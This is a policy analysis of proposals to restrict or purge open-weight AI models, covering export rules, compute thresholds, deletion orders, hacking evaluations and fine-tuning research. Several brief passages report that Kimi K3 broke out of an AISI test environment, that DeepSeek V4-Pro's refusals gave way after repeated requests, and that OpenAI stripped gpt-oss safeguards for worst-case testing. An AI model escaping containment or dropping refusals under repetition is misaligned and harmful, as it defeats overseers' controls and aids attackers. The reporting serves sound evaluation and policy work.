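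Nobody saw how the arrangement worked in practice. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 with a regulation that, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), describes the old rule as never enforced. The new regulation, which concerns chips, treats existing arrangements much more strictly. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to the law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). Officials can set such a deadline because the operator has to keep running the chips to provide the service, whereas people can go on using a published model without further action from its developer.

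### China's three tests

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to the American law firm Akin's summary of the draft, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

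The compute and parameter tests cover different models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft by a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October. The highest training compute was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but four models had passed two trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The results differ because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. If a model uses a twentieth of its weights at a time, training it on a given text takes roughly a twentieth of the compute it would take if the model used all of them.

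Several tests are harder to evade than one. A compute threshold alone would have missed every Chinese model then available. ChinaTalk points out that the number of parameters is a design choice, so a company could avoid the parameter test by stopping just below two trillion. The ranking test might still catch that model.

But the ranking test is much harder to apply. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms without naming any, and these often disagree. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls it receives worldwide. Counting calls could bring in a cheap, popular model that isn't especially capable. A ranking also depends on what competitors do. A model ranked eleventh in March could need a licence in April because a rival withdrew, then no longer need one in May because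 two stronger models appeared.

A control that depends on changing rankings is a nuisance for exporters, but they can check the rankings before they send anything. It would be worse for people who already have a copy of a model, because a ban on possessing top-ten models would require them to follow the rankings for as long as they kept it. The ban would also stop covering each dangerous model once ten better ones existed.

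The draft avoids that problem by not covering published weights. Akin explains that none of the AI entries, including those for prohibited technologies, would apply to technology that had entered the public domain through open release or academic publication. Shivam observes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that developers abroad who have already downloaded a Chinese model would not have to stop using it.

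New open releases would fall under the controls, but the commerce ministry promises them automatic licences, with clearance essentially on filing, Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua. They add that the ministry would count installing a restricted model on foreign infrastructure as an export, but not selling access to it through an app or online interface, or supplying lightweight versions that run on a user's device. The Chinese government evidently worries more about losing the technology than about foreigners using it, so it is willing to permit small copies that a ban on dangerous capabilities might have to forbid.

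The difference between published and unpublished models gives companies a reason, as ChinaTalk notes, to release large models before the final rules arrive. Later versions of the catalogue wouldn't cover those models unless the ministries changed the public-domain exemption. The exemption probably wouldn't extend to an improved version that the developer had kept private. If somebody in another country fine-tuned the published weights, nothing would leave China, so the export rules would not obviously apply.

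Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once, so exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the listings themselves and the exemptions remain proposals. Registration hasn't stopped open releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week. That account comes from a government keen to show that the system is painless.

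The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the new listings as a proposal, with the details of the automatic licences unsettled. Companies had meanwhile begun to change what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched the latest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. Ding and Anderson connect these moves to the proposal and to other warnings from Beijing, but commercial reasons may also have mattered, particularly for Alibaba. A few decisions over one month can't show whether the draft will lead companies to rush out open releases or cut back on them.

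The ministries expect to revise the final text. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces their promise to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. For an export control, a model is outdated once it no longer gives China an advantage. The same reasoning couldn't apply to a safety ban, because a model that helps with a cyberattack doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

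### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American critics soon accused the company of building it by distilling leading US models. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The US government, which had threatened investigations and sanctions, now had to consider whether to restrict a model that Americans were already using.

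The White House preferred banning specific models to banning all Chinese ones, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. With a list of banned models, companies know which ones they may not use, and thousands of harmless models stay legal. But a ban on Kimi K3 would have to define which models derived from it were covered, and officials would need to write a new ban whenever a comparable model came out.

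Many large technology companies signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder notes that most signatories had a business interest in open models and that some wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of restrictions had commercial interests too. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, under pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors, were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. Such limits would slow the training of future Chinese models but would not affect those already released.

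In August the administration completed a framework under which American companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The White House didn't plan to publish it, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Officials were discussing Chinese models separately. They had considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and issuing an official warning against their models. An earlier idea would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee their security and accepted liability for breaches.

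A safety review would achieve much the same as that hosting proposal. The government could test the most capable open-weight models and forbid cloud companies and other businesses to offer any that failed. Models would pass or fail on what they could do, whether they were Chinese or American. There was some evidence for doing this. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. They also report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The government had already imposed tighter limits on closed models at home. Shivam recounts that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced systems.

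Opponents of a ban can accept this evidence and still doubt that a ban would help. The hackers in CrowdStrike's cases could keep using the copies they already had, wherever they were, while businesses that obeyed would lose useful tools, including some for defending their own systems. According to the Chinese ministry's statement, in CSET's translation, nearly 200 American start-ups had asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry was not a neutral source, but the dependence was real. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same ones. Kimi K3 also trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, as The Decoder points out, so banning it in July would have removed a weaker tool than others already on the market.

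The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the providers of the strongest Western models could block an attacker, but nobody could block one using a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. The objection about existing copies is much stronger. It narrows the purpose of a safety review to keeping a failed model off hosting sites and large data centres. Officials would also have to repeat the review as people fine-tuned the model.

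### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has shown that a government can, in some cases, compel a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which it had accused of misleading users of its photo app about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with users' facial data, and required the company to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. A year later the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children who had used its Kurbo diet app.

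These orders covered derivatives more simply than any of the compute thresholds. If a company had used the data at issue, or a model built from it, to make another model, the company had to delete that model too, however little training it involved. This was workable because the company had done the training and could trace how each model was made. The FTC didn't need a capability test either, since its complaint was about how the companies had obtained or kept the data.

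It also didn't need to search for the files, because it was dealing with a named company that presumably controlled all the copies, and with executives who could face penalties if they lied. A sworn statement is weaker evidence than an inspection, and an employee could have taken a copy home, so this doesn't prove that every copy disappeared. But the company had little to gain from hiding a model it couldn't openly use or sell.

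Deletion is harder to carry out when other firms hold copies. In 2023, the FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops and required it to delete its images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that had received this material to delete it, and ask them for written confirmation. It could do that because it knew who those firms were. OpenAI doesn't know who downloaded gpt-oss-120b, and it has no contract requiring those people to reply.

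## Which released models fall above and below a line

The compute thresholds in these treaties, bills and export rules run from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and a purge could use any of them. The table shows where some well-known open-weight models would fall. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers used and labels each estimate confident, likely or speculative. Epoch also combines each model's test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For comparison, OpenAI's closed models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 score 150 and 158. Figures marked "arithmetic" come from applying the six-operations rule to the developer's own numbers, counting only active weights (those the model uses for each token).

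| Model | Released | Parameters | Training FLOP | Basis | ECI | Lowest line that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 8 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely | 115.5 | 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, confident | 129.1 | 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident | 139.9 | 10²⁵ |
| SmolLM3 | Jul 2025 | 3 billion | 2 × 10²³ | arithmetic | — | 10²⁴ |
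| Qwen3-235B | Jul 2025 | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely | 145.8 | 10²⁵ |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 120 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, confident | 140.8 | 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely | 148.2 | 10²⁵ |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | — | — | no estimate | 149.9 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | arithmetic | — | 10²⁵, narrowly |
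| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | rough range | — | probably 10²⁶ |

The ECI scores date from May 2026, and a dash marks a missing figure.

A line at 10²³ FLOP would remove every model here with a known figure, even SmolLM3. A line at 10²⁴ would keep SmolLM3 and a few older models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, but remove Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a good laptop. Gemma 2 9B took about a third as much compute as Llama 3.1 8B and scores four points higher, although the error ranges overlap. Only a line at 10²⁵ would divide the large models from each other, and it would divide them poorly. A line at 10²⁶ would probably remove nothing.

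### Llama 3.1 405B and the models that beat it

Meta used about eleven times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for R1, and about eight times as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. A purge at 10²⁵ FLOP would delete Llama and leave the other two, which Epoch scores 11 and 12 points higher. Both gaps are larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Measurement error is unlikely to explain them, because Epoch's range for Llama ends at 133.6, while the ranges for R1 and gpt-oss-120b start at 137.4 and 135.3. The purge would also delete the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 128.9.

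Age is part of the explanation. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, took more compute than Kimi K2.5 did and scores 26 points lower. But models of the same age and compute can also score very differently. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, and DeepSeek released an updated R1 the following month. Epoch puts both at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so any compute line would put them on the same side, yet R1 scores 142.2 and Scout 130.6.

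Llama 3.1 405B's score may understate what people could make of it. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 133.1 before DeepSeek turned it into R1, and similar training might improve Llama too. That is a fair reason not to dismiss Llama as harmless, but it does little to justify the 10²⁵ line, because people can also improve the models below it, and most of those take less compute to work with. R1, for example, uses a small fraction of its weights for each token, while Llama uses all of them.

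### Why the compute figures are unreliable

Developers often leave out a number needed to calculate training compute. The model card for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's largest release, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, but no training-token count or compute total. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for the earlier Kimi K2, the training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and K3 would fall just below a removal threshold of 10²⁵. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and K3 would be above the threshold. The second figure seems more likely, since ChinaTalk's highest estimate for any released Chinese model was also about 2 × 10²⁵. K3 is almost certainly below 10²⁶, which would have taken about 160 trillion tokens.

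An outsider can misjudge even the number of active weights. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate blocks, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number as 16 out of 896. An official working from that ratio alone would have estimated 50 billion active weights, less than half the true number, because other parts of the model process every token.

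Some published estimates of training compute rest on guesses. Epoch AI estimates that training a 2024 version of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Z.ai had disclosed ten trillion training tokens, but the parameter count of 200 billion came from unsourced speculation on another website. If the model had fewer than about 167 billion parameters, the total would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of that size hardly matters for research on trends, but in a purge it would decide whether holding the file was a crime.

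A government could order developers within its reach to hand over their training records. That would help with Meta or OpenAI, but less with a foreign company, and not at all with one that had closed and kept no records. Relying on these records might also leave the newest models unclassified for months. Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, scored 151.6 in Epoch's May table, higher than any open-weight model in the table above, but Epoch had no compute estimate for it.

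Even with complete records, there would be a dispute about which compute to count. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active weights, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3% below 10²⁵, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The calculation leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek made specialist models for several fields, including mathematics and coding, and then distilled them into one model. V4-Pro would be legal if the law counted only the original training run, but it might well cross the line if the law also counted the compute that went into the specialists.

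GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a clearer example of the same problem. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would give both models the same figure.

Distillation from another company's model is harder still to account for. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If it is true, part of GLM-5.2's ability came from training runs that would not appear in its own record. Adding the teachers' compute to the student's total would be a poor remedy, because it would push a tiny model over the line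 if somebody had trained it on a few pages of a large model's text.

### Size as a substitute for compute

A limit on the number of weights is easier to check, since anyone with the file can count them, but it would sort the models differently. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. Its training took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2 has more than twice as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. A limit of 500 billion weights would keep Llama and remove K2, while a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would do the opposite.

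Size and training compute both become less reliable guides to capability as training methods improve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the base model of V4.1-Flash, released in September, matches that of V4-Pro overall, with 8 or 16 billion active weights against V4-Pro's 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes much of this to better selection of training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the 375-billion-weight version of its model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools. That version has 23 billion active weights, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if trained on about 72 trillion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Both sets of results come from the companies that made the models, and independent tests might be less favorable. Even then, a line that removed V4-Pro for its size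 or compute would probably leave a similarly capable model available.

### What sixteen chips can hold

Hardware limits also divide models by size, even if the law sets no size threshold. The 16 H100s that MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored have 80 GB of memory each, or 1,280 GB in all. A model's weights take up one byte per parameter at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Fits in 1,280 GB? |
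|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 60 GB | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 800 GB | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | no |

These are minimum figures. V4-Pro stores only its experts at 4 bits and uses more bits for the rest, and every model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Developers have been reducing this working memory. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

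By this estimate, K3 is the only model in the table that a private group couldn't run, though there are several ways to run even K3 within MIRI's limit. The limit applies to computing speed, not memory. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB, so 16 of them hold 2,256 GB, enough for K3. A group could also compress K3 to 3 bits per weight, which would shrink it to 1,050 GB with some loss of quality. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 efficiently, but a single user could manage with fewer.

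The weights could also be stored in a server's ordinary memory, which no chip limit covers. This is much slower, because the computer has to read all of K3's active weights, about 52 GB at 4 bits, for each token. If its memory delivers 400 GB a second, it can produce at most seven or eight tokens a second for one user. That is enough for a conversation, but long automated tasks would be very slow.

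Older chips can also work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash, a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights, on AMD's MI250 chips, which have no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic. The software had to unpack the weights as the model ran, which slowed it down.

A memory limit would also keep out less capability as small models improved. An August 2025 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems of any kind within a year.

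### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of what a cut-off date would exempt. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous October it had put the lag at three months and seven points, but a change that small could be due to chance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was still nine points ahead.

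The lag seems longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. In one part of the testing, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

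The other part used simulated company networks. Breaking fully into the main one took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this part as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than the first part had tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill. Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

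Later measurements broadly agree. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on its hacking index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

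If the lag between closed and open-weight models held steady, a ban that exempted everything released before January 2027 would therefore probably exempt models about as good at hacking as the best closed ones of June to September 2026. But the lag may not hold steady. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. If an open-weight model did so a week before the cut-off, the exemption would cover a model far better at hacking than lawmakers had planned for.

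AISI's results also count against a purge at 10²⁵ FLOP. By the usual calculation, V4-Pro falls just below that line, so people would keep a model that matches Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks but lose Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost two years older.

### What the scores leave out

None of these figures measures danger directly. The ECI combines many tests, so a model with a modest score may still be very good at one harmful task. The 11-point gap between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B is good evidence that a compute line is a poor way to sort models by general ability, but it doesn't show whether either model can help someone build a weapon. AISI also cautions against using its hacking results to judge other abilities.

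AISI's tests could understate or overstate a model's abilities. AISI made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform their best, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. But its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and real companies would be harder to break into.

Direct demonstrations give lawmakers information they can't get from a model's size or training compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet released them in an update, so ordinary users were still exposed. The attacks worked on six releases, needed only one click from the victim, and cost roughly $1,000 each to produce.

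The danger also depends on how much a model costs to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, the weaker model, for each one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

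The number of people who hold a model also matters, but the evidence on it is poor. Casper and colleagues published a count in March 2026 of more than three million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b. Downloads are an unreliable measure of holders because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, and a single downloaded copy may reach hundreds of people through other channels. The count still suggests that purging gpt-oss-120b would affect a great many users. At 60 GB, the model also fits on one H100, so far more of those users can run it privately than could run K3.

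## Experiments on making older models more capable

Epoch AI's scores measure models roughly as their developers released them. People who hold the weights can make a model more capable by fine-tuning it or building software around it, and several research groups have measured how much this helps. Most of their tests cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Few involve hacking or biology, so anyone judging how dangerous an exempted model could become has to rely partly on results from harmless tasks.

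### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Davidson, Denain and colleagues in December 2023, reviews ways to improve a model after its first training run. It sorts them into five kinds: giving the model tools, changing the prompt, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning. Researchers had tested these methods on different benchmarks, and ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a quiz. The paper therefore expresses each improvement as the extra training compute that would produce the same gain.

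Suppose a model trained with C operations scores p on a benchmark, and p* with an enhancement. Let C′ be the training compute that a model of the same family would need to score p* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The calculation assumes that the model was trained efficiently, meaning that C is the least compute that could have produced p. This assumption fits small open-weight models badly, because developers often train them on far more text than is efficient to get the best model of a convenient size.

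C′ is hard to find because hardly anyone trains a series of larger models just to measure it. Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases in which an enhanced small model had beaten a larger plain one, rather than running their own experiments. For example, the developers of Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. This is only a minimum, because Toolformer might also have beaten a model larger than GPT-3.

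The table gives one example of each kind from the review.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | an agent that plans and retries coding tasks | over 10 | none | 80 times |
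| Choosing answers | a second model picks the best of 100 | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative as a set.

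A 20-fold gain in effective compute would take SmolLM3 from 2 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek used for R1. That wouldn't make SmolLM3 as good as R1, because each gain was measured on a particular benchmark. Giving a model a calculator helps it with arithmetic and little else, whereas extra pre-training improves it at most tasks. In the review's most extreme case, fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions raised its scores on instruction-following tests as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Multiplying SmolLM3's compute by that figure would give 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American and Chinese export rules.

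The figures are also old. Developers now train many models to reason and use tools before releasing them, so someone who downloads one of these models can't get the same gain again.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that an older model could learn to reason from a small set of examples. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics and science. Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model, generated reasoning and an answer for each question. The team then chose 1,000 well-formatted examples across 50 subject areas, mostly questions that two Qwen models, including the one they planned to train, had answered incorrectly.

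After fine-tuning, the researchers added some simple scaffolding called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues, often catching a mistake. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with DeepSeek's models for comparison.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
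|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | — | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AIME is an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 papers, the original model solved 8, the fine-tuned model solved 15, and the fine-tuned model with budget forcing solved 17. With so few problems, a difference of two could easily be luck, but a rise from 8 to 17 probably isn't, and scores on the other tests also rose. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the model answered about 21 more correctly than before.

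Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their model in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, about 400 times below the level at which MIRI's proposed monitoring would begin. This figure leaves out the work of writing and sorting 59,000 examples to choose 1,000 for training. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, did around 30% worse on AIME on average than the model trained on the team's final selection. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement over that selection. The team published its chosen examples, so anyone repeating the training can skip the writing and sorting.

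Only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions were correct, so the model seems to have learned a way of working through problems more than any particular answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also presents s1, takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. That would explain why so little training had such a large effect. It would also mean that a regulator who tested the original Qwen model in the ordinary way would have missed an ability that 26 minutes of training could bring out.

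*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a larger scale, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 examples. The table includes the 32-billion-weight model, which DeepSeek trained from the base version of Qwen2.5, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues used the Instruct version. With more training examples, it scored 16 points higher than s1-32B on AIME but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA. It also trailed its teacher, R1, by much more on GPQA's science questions than on MATH500.

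DeepSeek's published settings imply an upper limit on the training compute. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data, with at most 32,768 tokens per example. If every example had been that long, the 32-billion-weight model would have needed about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventh of MIRI's post-training cap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum is under 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which wouldn't need approval.

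Holders can also repeat the process when a better teacher model becomes available. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up, s1.1, that replaced Gemini's worked reasoning with R1's, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the result better. R1's contribution was entirely in a text file, which would still exist if R1 itself were purged.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

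OpenAI has come closest to measuring what determined misusers could do with fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to get as much biological and hacking ability as possible out of gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They also removed the model's safeguards. They used OpenAI's own training tools and assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

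Overall, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on the company's own tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

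The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, it did about as well as o3 on average and beat an updated DeepSeek-R1 by three to five points. But it was still worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer several times and took the most common answer, but this gave no further improvement on the two biology tests where they tried it.

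This evidence is reassuring but limited. OpenAI was testing its own product and deciding whether to release it, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, and they acknowledge that their comparison understates the worst those models could do. Finally, they tested the methods available in August 2025, so their results don't show what someone might get out of the same weights two years later.

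The contrast with s1 is likely due to the starting models. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1 started from, had much more room to improve at reasoning. So an older model that its developer barely post-trained may be further from its limit than a newer one with a higher score.

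### The capability boundary

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the results people had already achieved to study how far post-training could take a model, which single experiments don't show. They collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. They then estimated the capability boundary, which is the score that 98% of post-trained models did not exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. They used the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because every family of models has outliers.

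On each benchmark they fitted the curve

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-ten logarithm of pre-training compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts near a floor of y₀, climbs at a rate set by β and flattens at y₀ + L. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, and 42% on GPQA.

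Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary moved by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. If it had not moved, about 98% of the newer models would again fall below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction following, more of the newer models scored above the old boundary.

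The benchmarks differ because post-training can raise scores much more on some than on others. Before post-training, models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. This fits the idea that models gain knowledge mainly in pre-training, and that post-training mostly teaches them to use what they have already learned.

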